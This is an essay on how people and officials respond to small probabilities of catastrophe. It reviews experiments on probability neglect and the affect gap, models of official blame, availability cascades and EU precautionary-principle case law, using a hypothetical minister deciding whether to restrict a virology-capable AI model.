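The odds of a bad outcome can affect people's decisions without much changing how they feel. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein cites, the odds affected how much people would pay for an investment but had little effect on how worried they said they were. A minister could therefore feel equally alarmed by a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-million risk, yet respond to them differently.

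When the economist Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting risk information from government and industry, they gave more weight to the more alarming account, whichever side it came from. Sunstein also cites evidence that discussing a very unlikely harm makes people more concerned about it, even when the discussion is mostly trustworthy reassurance. The second adviser may therefore frighten the minister further by explaining at length why an attack is unlikely.

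### Attempts to repeat the findings

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology experiments with volunteers from 36 countries and territories. One was the first study in Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper. In the original, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When they were sure to get their choice, 35% took the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. This fits the theory that an affect-rich prize, such as a kiss, loses less of its appeal than money does when it becomes unlikely.

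The replication had 7,218 participants. Of these, 51% preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. The effect size *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.74 in the original study and −0.08 in the replication. The minus sign means the difference ran slightly against the prediction.

The original kiss study should now count for very little. But Klein and colleagues did not retest the shock study, and the entry for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat any part of the paper. A kiss is also a pleasant outcome, so the failed replication is weaker evidence about fear than a failed replication of the shock study would be. Still, the $7 and $10 figures come from the same paper and theory, and the answers were hypothetical, so the figures are weaker evidence than their prominence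 in Sunstein's argument suggests.

Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave people real shocks and found nothing unusual about how they weighed the odds. Their 37 participants lay in a scanner with electrodes on one foot. In the first 120 trials they experienced shocks of various strengths and probabilities. They then made 60 choices, such as between a one-in-six chance of a strong shock and a one-in-three chance of a milder one. Berns and colleagues used the choices to estimate each person's decision weights, with a formula from prospect theory:

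$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\left(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here *p* is the probability and *w(p)* the weight it receives. If *γ* is 1, people weigh probabilities accurately. If it is lower, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The median *γ* for shocks was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 and 0.70 that earlier studies had found for imaginary losses of money.

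With *γ* at 0.69, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 4% and a 99% chance a weight of about 95%. People should then pay about 24 times as much to avoid the larger risk, but Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants offered only 1.4 times as much when the risk was a shock. This comparison applies the formula outside the range of the data, because Berns and colleagues never used odds below one in six. Their participants had also felt the shocks, seen the odds as pie charts and practised for an hour or more, whereas someone hearing about an engineered epidemic has had no such practice. Still, the Berns experiment suggests that fear of pain alone does not stop people from using probabilities.

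### The affect gap

Most of the later evidence comes from choices about medicines. Psychologists have found that people choose differently when the options are drugs with possible side effects than when they are lotteries with equivalent money losses. They call this difference the affect gap. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz measured it in three studies, reported in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*.

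The participants in the first study were 40 students in Basel. They imagined being ill and choosing between two equally effective drugs, one of which always caused a particular side effect. They said how much extra they would pay for the drug without it. The median answers for 12 side effects ran from 10 Swiss francs for fatigue to 50 for memory loss. Each student then saw pairs of drugs that might cause different side effects and chose one drug from each pair. They also chose between lotteries in pairs that had the same odds as the drugs but replaced each side effect with the amount the student would pay to avoid it.

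Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A causes fever with a probability of 15%, and drug B causes insomnia with a probability of 10%. Drug B has the lower expected loss, at 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs compared with 0.15 × 20 = 3 francs for A. A student who ignores the percentages and avoids the worse outcome, insomnia, will choose A. That student is following the maximin rule, which Pachur and colleagues call minimax because it minimises the maximum loss.

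Students chose the better-value option 49.4% of the time when the options involved drug side effects and 61.0% of the time when they involved money. Their choice between two drugs differed from their choice between the matching lotteries in 46.4% of cases.

Careless answers could also produce reversals. To check, Pachur and colleagues tested which rule best explained each student's choices. Each rule assigns a value *V* to an option. If *x* is the loss, written as a negative number, and *p* its probability, then *V* is *xp* under the expected-value rule and simply *x* under minimax. Since nobody follows a rule perfectly, a further formula turns the two values into a probability of choosing option A:

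$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\theta V(A)}}{e^{\theta V(A)} + e^{\theta V(B)}}$$

The larger *θ* is, the more reliably the person picks the option that the rule favours. The researchers set *θ* for each student and each rule to match the student's choices as closely as possible. They then scored the rule by the probabilities it had given to the choices the student really made:

$$G^2 = -2\sum_j \ln f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the probability of the student's choice in problem *j*. A lower score means a better fit. Tossing a coin for each of the 13 problems scores 18.0, and if neither rule beat that, the researchers classified the student as guessing or using some other rule. The table shows the results for the first study and for a third one, which repeated it with 96 students.

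| Study and type of choice | Expected value | Minimax | Guessing or another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, money | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Study 1, side effects | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Study 3, money | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Study 3, side effects | 20% | 76% | 4% |

Carelessness does not seem to explain the gap, because slightly fewer students, not more, looked like guessers when choosing between drugs. The second study found a similar gap for pleasant outcomes. Its 80 students chose the better-value option 70.5% of the time for hotel extras such as a sea view and 83.9% of the time for matching sums of money.

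The third study also hid the probabilities and outcomes behind boxes on a screen, so that the researchers could count how often students opened each. For money, students opened probabilities and outcomes equally often, about 5.5 times each per choice. For side effects, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. Most of them therefore looked at the odds several times but chose as if the odds didn't matter.

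Pachur and colleagues also found that prospect theory explained the side-effect choices about as well as minimax. In both side-effect studies, the best-fitting version of prospect theory gave nearly the same weight to every probability between impossible and certain, so it came close to ignoring probability, as minimax does.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, gave 82 people 44 problems about money and 44 about side effects, enough to compare prospect theory with minimax, a rule that ignores probability, for each person. Among the 42 who saw side effects without prices, prospect theory best described 95% of people when they chose about money, and minimax described nobody. When the same people chose about side effects, minimax best described 31% and prospect theory 29%, while neither fitted the remaining 40%. Complete neglect of probability therefore describes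 only about a third of them well, even when they are choosing about side effects.

One objection is that people can easily multiply 20 francs by 15% but not a fever by 15%. Suter and colleagues tested this by showing the other 40 participants their own prices next to the side effects. Seeing the prices made no significant difference.

Emotion may still be the wrong explanation. When participants rated how upset they would be on a ten-point scale, the side effects averaged 6.3 and the matching money losses 5.7, which is a small difference to explain such a large gap in choices. Suter and colleagues accept that they cannot be certain emotion caused the gap. They did find that people were less sensitive to the odds when the side effects were more upsetting, and the same was true of money losses. But the more upsetting money losses were also much bigger, so size could explain that part of the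 result.

A brain-imaging experiment offers some evidence that people process the two kinds of choice differently. In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015) scanned 23 people and found that some brain regions were more active when they chose about money. Activity in those regions rose and fell with the weight people gave to the probabilities. The sample was small, and inferring thoughts from active brain regions is unreliable.

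The gap does not seem to come from a lack of time or mental capacity. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues told about half of 153 Belgian students to choose as fast as possible and the rest to take their time. The typical choice took 3.0 seconds in the hurried group and 4.8 seconds in the other. In both groups, about 61% of students chose between drugs by avoiding the outcome that would upset them more, whatever its probability. Philips and colleagues suggest that people may be trying to avoid regret, or that upsetting outcomes draw their attention away from the odds.

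The gap also appears outside student samples. In a comparison of 100 people aged 18 to 29 with 100 aged 65 to 80, both groups chose more cautiously, and picked the better-value option less often, when side effects were at stake. The affect gap is therefore much better supported than the kiss study's finding. But Pachur co-wrote all of these studies, and most used much the same list of side effects, so confirmation by an unconnected group would make the finding more secure.

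These theories imply conflicting approaches for the second adviser. If people give too much weight to small probabilities, as Rottenstreich and Hsee believe, the adviser should draw less attention to them. If people ignore probabilities, the adviser should make them more prominent, and Pachur and colleagues suggest using grids of icons. Sunstein adds that people think harder about odds when they can see what they would lose by taking a precaution. If so, the adviser might do better to begin with the vaccine research that a restriction would delay than with the figure of one in ten thousand.

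### Safe or unsafe

People also dismiss small risks entirely. Sunstein cites insurance experiments in which people treated risks below some level of probability as zero and would pay little or nothing for cover, but would pay far more than the expected loss to cover risks above that level. They seemed to be deciding whether they were safe or unsafe, with little interest in how likely the loss was.

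In an extreme case that Sunstein mentions, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%. Sunstein thinks that individuals can often reasonably ignore such small risks, but that a government cannot. If each of 200 million people faces a risk of 1 in 500,000, about 400 of them will die.

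The same way of thinking makes people much keener to reduce a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, although both changes remove one percentage point. This helps explain why "it could happen" is so hard to answer. The second adviser can lower the estimate as far as the evidence allows, but the minister may want to hear that the chance is zero. Sunstein quotes John Weingart's remark that for people who are inclined to worry, "degrees of unlikeliness seem to provide no comfort."

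Recent experience often determines whether people take a risk seriously or ignore it. More people insure against earthquakes just after one happens, and the number declines as memories fade. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, even though the probability of another flood may not have changed.

Laboratory studies of learning from experience find a similar neglect of rare events. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trying it repeatedly. The readers chose as if rare outcomes mattered more than their probability justified, while the people who learned by trying chose as if those outcomes mattered less, partly because many had seldom or never seen one. Someone who tries a gamble 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome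 that has a 1% chance on each try.

Most people's experience of AI is of this second kind. They have used chatbots many times without a catastrophe, which may make a warning about an epidemic seem far-fetched. An incident in the news could quickly have the opposite effect. These findings support only part of Furedi's thesis that possibility claims tend to win. They suggest that a probability estimate often has little influence on the public, but people may respond with indifference as easily as with alarm.

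### Are lay people being irrational?

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, defends the public against the charge of irrationality. Experts mostly count expected deaths. Other people also care about whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, whether it falls unfairly on some groups, and how much they dread it. Slovic considers these concerns legitimate and argues that experts and the public should each "respect the insights and intelligence of the other." These concerns apply to AI because most of the people killed by an engineered epidemic would have had no say in whether a company released the model that helped create it.

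Sunstein agrees that governments should give extra weight to painful deaths and to risks that fall mainly on poor people. But he doubts that such values explain most of the disagreement between experts and the public. He thinks neglect of probability is a large part of why people worry about shark attacks or terrorism far more than experts do.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about how people respond when the odds change. Someone who especially resents a risk that others have imposed might pay extra to avoid it at any probability, but should still pay more when it is more likely. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry, with radon, a natural gas that collects in basements. Raising the risk tenfold, from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000, did not change people's responses to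 nuclear waste but did change their responses to radon, which favours Sunstein's explanation.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention a possible reply from Slovic's side. People may want compensation for the outrage itself, and that part of their payment would not depend on the odds. A similar account only partly fits the shock experiment. People might pay about $7 to avoid the worry, however unlikely the shock, and about $3 more to avoid the shock itself. That would explain the medians of $7 and $10 without any neglect of probability. But it predicts a payment of about $10 to avoid a certain shock, and the actual median was $19.86.

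Sunstein accepts that worry is a real harm and that relieving it can sometimes justify regulation. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare some airport screening to the sound of police horses at night, which reassures residents even if patrol cars would catch more criminals. But this argument justifies spending only as much as the relief is worth. It would not support a $1 billion restriction promoted as saving lives if something much cheaper would calm people equally well.

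The charge of irrationality also depends on good probabilities being available. Sunstein concedes that people who lack them may have reason to concentrate on the worst outcome. The experts and forecasters Righetti consulted about engineered viruses gave baseline estimates that differed by a factor of 100. A member of the public who gives little weight to any one of these estimates may be responding to the uncertainty. It is harder to excuse someone who would react the same way if all the estimates were a thousand times lower.

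### Experiments on AI risk messages

No published experiment appears to have varied both the odds of an AI catastrophe and the vividness of its description. The arsenic study would be easy to adapt. Participants would read either a plain or a graphic account of an AI-assisted epidemic, with a yearly probability of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and then say whether they supported a restriction with a stated cost. If Sunstein is right, the hundredfold difference in probability should affect support less among those who read the graphic account.

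The closest work varies the message people read but not the odds of the outcome. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and did not reduce their concern about present harms. Overall, participants were still much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

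A possibility claim about AI can raise concern, but these experiments can't show whether a low probability estimate would have lowered it. The results on medicines and shocks may not apply to AI, because those participants were considering harm to themselves and often spending their own money. An AI catastrophe would mostly kill strangers, and the cost of preventing it would fall largely on companies and their customers. People might give the odds less weight when somebody else bears the cost, or they might feel less fear and treat the danger as zero.

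## Why officials guard against some worst cases and ignore others

So far the minister has been weighing harm to the public. Ministers also have careers to protect, and the decision that serves the public best can put those careers at risk.

### A model of blame

Suppose the minister thinks only about the personal consequences. Let *B* be the price the minister pays, in reputation or office, if the virology model goes on release and someone uses it in an attack. Let *K* be the price of restricting the model and taking the blame for a measure that looks needless. Releasing the model has an expected personal cost of *pB*. If the minister restricts it, no attack happens, nobody can tell whether one would have, and the minister pays *K*. The minister therefore restricts when

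$$pB > K \quad\text{, that is,}\quad p > \frac{K}{B}$$

If people blamed the minister only for restrictions that really were needless, the average penalty for restricting would be $(1-p)K$ and the threshold would be $K/(K+B)$. This is almost the same as $K/B$ when *K* is much smaller than *B*.

Society's break-even probability is *C/H*, and *K/B* need not be close to it. In the earlier example, a $1 billion restriction prevents a $1 trillion attack, so society breaks even at 1 in 1,000. Suppose *K/B* is 1 in 10,000, because an attack would end the minister's career while a needless restriction would bring a week of bad headlines. If the true probability is 1 in 2,000, the minister restricts, and the public pays $1 billion to remove an expected loss of $500 million.

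Now suppose the restriction would hurt a few large companies and well-known laboratories, which would complain loudly and support the minister's opponents. *K* rises until *K/B* is 1 in 50. The minister then releases the model even if the probability of an attack is 1 in 200. The public bears an expected loss of $5 billion that it could have avoided for $1 billion.

*B* also has a ceiling, because a minister can lose office only once, whether a hundred people die or ten million. As the possible harm grows, society's break-even probability falls while the minister's threshold stays roughly the same, so the model predicts the worst neglect for the largest catastrophes. The model is crude, since many officials care about the public as well as themselves, but it shows how the same self-interest can produce both kinds of mistake.

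### Blame after an attack

A low probability would protect the minister if people considered it when assigning blame. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) tested this with terrorism. In principle, people want governments to use probabilities. When 60 students chose among five rules for an anti-terrorism budget, 55% wanted to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, and almost nobody wanted to focus on the attacks that would attract the most blame.

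In the first study, 111 Princeton students rated from 0 to 6 how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent attacks on landmarks such as the Empire State Building. Blame averaged 3.50 for a hijacked plane and 2.90 for a truck bomb, although both attacks had the same death toll in the descriptions. Later in the session, the students rated from 0 to 10 how likely terrorists were to try each method. The truck bomb averaged 4.70 and the plane 3.69, so the students assigned more blame for the attack they considered less likely.

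The second study surveyed about 300 members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom weigh outcomes by their probabilities in their work. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, others rated how likely each attack was, and everyone then said how much budget priority each attack deserved. The average correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.63 between blame and budget priority, but only 0.23 between likelihood and budget priority. Among analysts with a doctorate and at least ten years' experience, the figures were 0.73 and 0.20.

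This doesn't show that the analysts were trying to avoid blame. In a third study, with 115 adults, budget priority matched the severity of an attack more closely (0.94) than it matched blame (0.79). Once the researchers controlled for severity, the link between blame and priority was no longer significant. People may simply assign both money and blame according to how bad an attack would be.

In the fourth study, half of 180 adults saw a ranking of 12 attacks by likelihood, which they believed came from experts. The ranking made people give more budget priority to the more likely attacks, raising the correlation between likelihood and priority from about zero to 0.67, but blame remained unrelated to likelihood. The groups had only about 18 people each, and the change in budget priorities was only just significant. If the result holds, the second adviser's estimate can help a minister defend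 a decision before an attack but won't help much afterward. The first adviser's warning would still be in the files and might well increase the blame, although none of the studies tested that.

McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they surveyed no policymakers and analysed no real decisions. They also asked only about blame for failing to prevent an attack, which corresponds to *B*, so their results don't measure *K*. They suggest giving some security officials fixed or lifelong terms, as judges have. That would reduce both *B* and *K*, leaving officials freer to follow the public interest but also to do nothing.

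### Action bias

People also like acting for its own sake. *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (Patt and Zeckhauser, 2000) defines "action bias" as a liking for action that people carry over into situations where the usual reasons for acting don't apply. In its surveys, people chose to improve one environmental site over preventing another from getting worse, even though the wording made that distinction arbitrary. Action bias may therefore do little to encourage precautions against catastrophe, because a successful precaution leaves everything looking as it did before.

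Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect governments to show more action bias when officials can claim credit for acting or face blame for not acting, and when the people who demand action don't pay for it. One of their examples is the US limit on arsenic in drinking water. Three days before leaving office, the Clinton administration proposed cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the change, then adopted the stricter limit after a public outcry. By one estimate, the annual cost per household was $0.86 in the largest water districts and $163 in some of the smallest. A cost-benefit analysis would have favoured a stricter limit for large districts than for small ones.

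Overreaction can also kill people. A presidential commission expected the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to cause less than one case of cancer. The accident still helped stop the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think the coal and oil plants that utilities built instead surely did more damage to health. Nobody can identify the people who fell ill because of that choice, so it is hard to blame any official for it.

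Zeckhauser and Sunstein caution that precautions against anthrax after the 2001 mail attacks may look excessive in hindsight only because no larger plot existed. They base their case on a pattern across many episodes, but a critic could reply that they chose most of those episodes as examples of overreaction.

### Availability cascades

Public alarm can grow until officials find it almost impossible to resist. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how alarm spreads through what they call an availability cascade. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, others find it easier to imagine, take it more seriously and talk about it in turn. Some adopt the belief because they know little and assume that others know more. Others hide their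 doubts to avoid disapproval, which makes agreement look wider than it is. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately set off a cascade.

Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls. The Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. Houses and a school were then built on the site. In 1978, after heavy rain made the canal overflow, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that the contamination it had found was not threatening. But the local press was already running frightening stories, and Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door organising protests.

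That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents were screaming "You're a murderer!" at him. He agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. In 1980 a panel Carey had set up endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its conclusion had little effect. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families in May, and later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

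In the blame model, Carey faced a large and immediate *B*, while taxpayers across the state paid to move the families. The cascade raised *B* without changing *p*. It also made a low estimate risky to defend, because people who questioned the alarming studies were accused of joining a cover-up.

Kuran and Sunstein think no one has proven that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. This does not show that the site was safe, and a national law on waste sites could be worthwhile even if the most famous one was harmless. The EPA had also begun drafting such a law before Love Canal drew publicity in 1978, though Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to its passage. They accept that publicity campaigns like this one often do good by drawing attention to problems that officials have ignored for years.

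### The one percent doctrine

Officials can also decide, as a matter of policy, to treat a small chance as a certainty. The best-known case comes from the journalist Ron Suskind's book about the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. That November, the director of the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the attacks. In the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind quotes Cheney as replying that the government had to treat even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb "as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. The quotation rests on Suskind's reporting. In the same account, as Time relates it, Cheney had just called the threat a "low-probability, high-impact event", so he did not think it was likely.

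If a nuclear terrorist attack would cost $1 trillion, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of $10 billion, and a response that removed the danger for less would be worth its cost. But an official who treats the attack as certain could justify spending up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much. The doctrine of treating a small chance as a certainty also gives officials no help in choosing between threats, because it calls for the same response to a 1% chance as to a 50% chance.

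According to Suskind, as cited in a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2006), Cheney later applied the same reasoning to Saddam Hussein's weapons. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think fear after September 11 helped cause the Iraq War, though they acknowledge other causes. Over the same period, the government did very little about climate change. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, Sunstein (2007) points out that the war had already cost the United States more than the expected cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases.

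### How US agencies neglect catastrophes

In the United States, cost-benefit analysis has done much more to restrain action than to prompt it. It seems suited to correcting both mistakes, because it makes officials multiply harms by their probabilities. But Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, explains that the White House office that Sunstein once ran only reviews rules that agencies propose. If an agency ignores a catastrophe and proposes no rule, the office has nothing to review, and the agency's decision does not undergo cost-benefit analysis.

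The law adds to the imbalance. An agency that wants to issue a major rule has to collect data, give reasons and invite public comments, and may still lose in court after years of work. It can avoid all of this by doing nothing. People can sue over unreasonable delay, but they have to prove so much that Livermore thinks this part of the law has almost no practical effect.

Some economists expect agencies to regulate too much, because their leaders want bigger budgets and wider powers. Livermore replies that officials' pay doesn't rise with their agencies' budgets, that expansion attracts hostile attention, and that some political appointees want to shrink the agencies they run. Companies sometimes seek rules that burden their competitors, but they also lobby against rules altogether. If they succeed in blocking rules, the risk falls on the public, which is larger and less organised.

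*B* can be close to zero when nobody knows whose job it was to prevent a disaster. Public health experts knew before covid-19 that a severe pandemic was possible, and earlier coronavirus outbreaks were a warning, but no agency had a clear duty to prepare the country. Livermore wrote in 2022 that it was difficult even to identify an agency that should start thinking about the risk from advanced AI and bioengineering.

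Most of the people who would benefit from preparation cannot vote in the country that pays for it. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) puts the death toll of covid-19 at 22 million. If a pandemic of that size happens once a century, it kills an average of 220,000 people a year. A programme that cost $1 billion a year and reduced the toll by 1% would spend about $450,000 for each life saved, a twentieth of the $9 million that US agencies used as the value of a life in 2014. But many of those lives would be in other countries, and many of the officials who funded the programme would leave office before it saved anyone.

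Even when agencies carry out an analysis, it can leave out catastrophes. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) examines the White House guidance in force since 2003. Where an agency could not estimate probabilities, the guidance suggested describing several plausible scenarios and considering more research before making a rule. It did not explain how to construct the scenarios or use the results. Farber concludes that the guidance treated such risks as "an afterthought" and warns that a desire for rigour can marginalise possible catastrophes.

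Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment that tried to value pandemic mitigation, bioterrorism prevention or the control of misaligned AI. Some of the climate models behind the government's estimate of the cost of carbon emissions left out extreme outcomes. The Supreme Court has also allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. Even when officials put a dollar value on a catastrophe, discounting can reduce it to almost nothing if the catastrophe is far enough in the future. Livermore calculates that at a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm of $1 trillion in 500 years counts for little more than $25 today.

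The first adviser is likely to lose in this setting, because an analyst who has no value for *p* may leave the catastrophe out, which has the same effect as setting *p* to zero.

Some of the catastrophes missing from the analyses may not have deserved a response. Inaction counts as neglect only if *p* is above *C/H*, and for many of these hazards nobody has compared the two. Livermore believes that worthwhile precautions exist for almost every kind of catastrophic risk, but he proposes a government-wide review to find them, so his claim is partly a prediction for now.

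### What decides which way officials err

A recent disaster seems to matter most. Livermore notes that officials can face harsh scrutiny for inaction after a conspicuous failure, such as the contamination of the water supply in Flint, Michigan. The pressure then fades, much as demand for earthquake insurance does. Kunreuther (2009), in *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication*, expects the same complacency about terrorism. *B* can therefore rise and fall while *p* stays the same. Memories can also discourage precaution. Sunstein points out that people who remember exaggerated warnings may dismiss the next one.

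Officials are also more likely to guard against a worst case when people have somebody to blame for it. Sunstein lists outrage among the reasons why Americans supported strong action against terrorism after 2001 but were fairly indifferent to climate change. It is easier to be angry with terrorists than with the sources of greenhouse gases, which include almost everybody. Residents of Love Canal could blame a chemical company and a governor, but few people could have named the official who failed to prepare for a pandemic.

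Who pays also affects which worst cases officials guard against. Taxpayers shared the cost of moving families from Love Canal, and few would have noticed it. Measures against climate change threaten organised industries and raise prices that people see every week. Sunstein predicts that Americans will support major steps only if the costs seem low or if new information, perhaps a dramatic incident, convinces them that they will benefit fairly soon.

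These explanations fit the cases, but Love Canal and terrorism both had a recent event and an obvious culprit, so we can't tell from them which factor matters more. The writers also knew how each case turned out before they explained it. As with Furedi's thesis, a fair test would also have to count the warnings that officials set aside.

The virology model has most of the features of worst cases that officials ignore. No AI-assisted epidemic has happened, there is no culprit yet, and the cost of a restriction would fall on companies that can afford lobbyists. If someone did use a model to start an epidemic, there would be a specific developer to blame, and the minister's *B* would rise immediately. The minister might then restrict every similar model, including some whose marginal risk was below the break-even probability both before and after the attack.

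## How courts treat a harm that is only possible

The virology model's developer can go to court if the minister restricts the model, and a campaign group can try to if the minister allows its release. In either case, whoever relies on the claim that an attack could happen will have to show, with evidence, that it meets a legal test. Judges in Europe and the United States, and the tribunals that settle trade disputes, have developed several such tests, mostly in cases about chemicals, food and wildlife.

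### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

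This modest rule removes one excuse for delay but does not specify what a government must do, and the term "cost-effective" keeps *C* in the calculation. It also leaves open how much evidence is needed before a worry counts as a threat. An adviser with incomplete evidence can rely on the rule, but it does little for one with no evidence.

The European Union's treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment, and they don't define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extended it to human, animal and plant health and explained when officials may use it. They should start with a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, that identifies potentially dangerous effects and gives "reasonable grounds for concern". If the evaluation can't settle how large the risk is, they may still act. Their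 measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, treat similar cases alike, take account of costs and benefits, and stay open to revision as new evidence comes in. The Commission added that a total ban will sometimes be disproportionate and that doing nothing is sometimes the right response.

Under EU law, the burden of proof depends on the product. Manufacturers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers must show that the product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. Officials who take a precautionary measure may shift the burden to the producer, but only case by case.

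### Antibiotics in animal feed

The leading European case began in December 1998, when the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers make law, banned four antibiotics as additives in animal feed. Farmers had used them for years in low doses to make animals grow faster. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in livestock could become resistant and pass on their resistance, leaving doctors without drugs for some dangerous infections. When the Council acted, nobody had proved that these additives caused resistance in people. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, sued to overturn the ban.

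Pfizer had a good argument, because the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined Denmark's evidence against virginiamycin and found no immediate risk to public health there. The committee thought a full risk assessment would need figures for how much resistance people acquired from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats that offered new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that the study added nothing. Danish doctors were not yet using the related human drugs. The Council therefore had no value for *p*, and its own experts disagreed with it.

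In September 2002, the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, ruled that the Council did not have to prove that the risk was real. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) reports that the court also barred officials from taking "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Officials must first have experts assess how probable and how serious the harm is, as thoroughly as the available science and time allow. Pfizer had accused the Council of pursuing "zero risk", and the judges agreed that this aim would be unlawful. According to the court's press release, in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the concept of risk "entails some probability" that the harm will occur.

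The court upheld the ban because the Council had more than conjecture. Three scientific studies supported a link, and the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended ending the practice. Resistance is also virtually irreversible once it develops. The judges allowed the Council to overrule its scientific committee, provided that the Council's reasons were of at least the same scientific standard as the committee's. In a parallel case brought by the manufacturer Alpharma over the antibiotic bacitracin zinc, the Council had not asked the committee about that drug, and the court accepted evidence about related antibiotics instead.

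So *Pfizer* requires evidence about probability but not a probability estimate. It also leaves politicians to decide how much risk is too much, so judges do not check whether *p* exceeds *C/H*. A minister who restricted the virology model using Righetti's six quantities and a set of experiments with novices would probably satisfy the test, even though the resulting estimates are very uncertain. A minister who had only the story of the biologist with a grudge would fail it.

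A weaker claim was enough while the case was pending. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the president reasoned that increased resistance in human medicine could not be ruled out and would have very serious consequences. That possibility helped keep the ban in force for three years before the court decided whether it was lawful.

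### European cases since *Pfizer*

European courts have kept the *Pfizer* approach, and regulators who follow it usually win. In 2021 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld restrictions on three pesticides that harm bees. Agence Europe's *Commission's decision to restrict use of three bee-killing neonicotinoid pesticides was justified* reports that the court relied on the precautionary principle. But in 2018 a lower court annulled most of the European Commission's restrictions on a fourth pesticide, fipronil, as EUbusiness reported. The Commission lost because it had not first assessed the consequences of acting, which include *C*.

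Regulators can also lose in court by handling the science carelessly. The EU had classified some powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer. In August 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that the classification was invalid. According to eco-INSTITUT (2025), a German testing laboratory, it did so because the EU's scientific committee had not considered everything relevant to assessing the key study.

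Judges are more lenient in an emergency. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a travel agency's challenge to a Belgian ban on non-essential travel to countries with high rates of covid-19. Bodson (2025) argues in *From COVID-19 to digital well-being* that the judgment lowers the standard of proof. A government no longer has to show that a restriction works, only that it seemed reasonably capable of working given what people knew at the time. The restriction also stands unless a milder one would obviously have worked as well. Bodson thinks the same reasoning could support limits on social media, since the court did not confine it to the pandemic.

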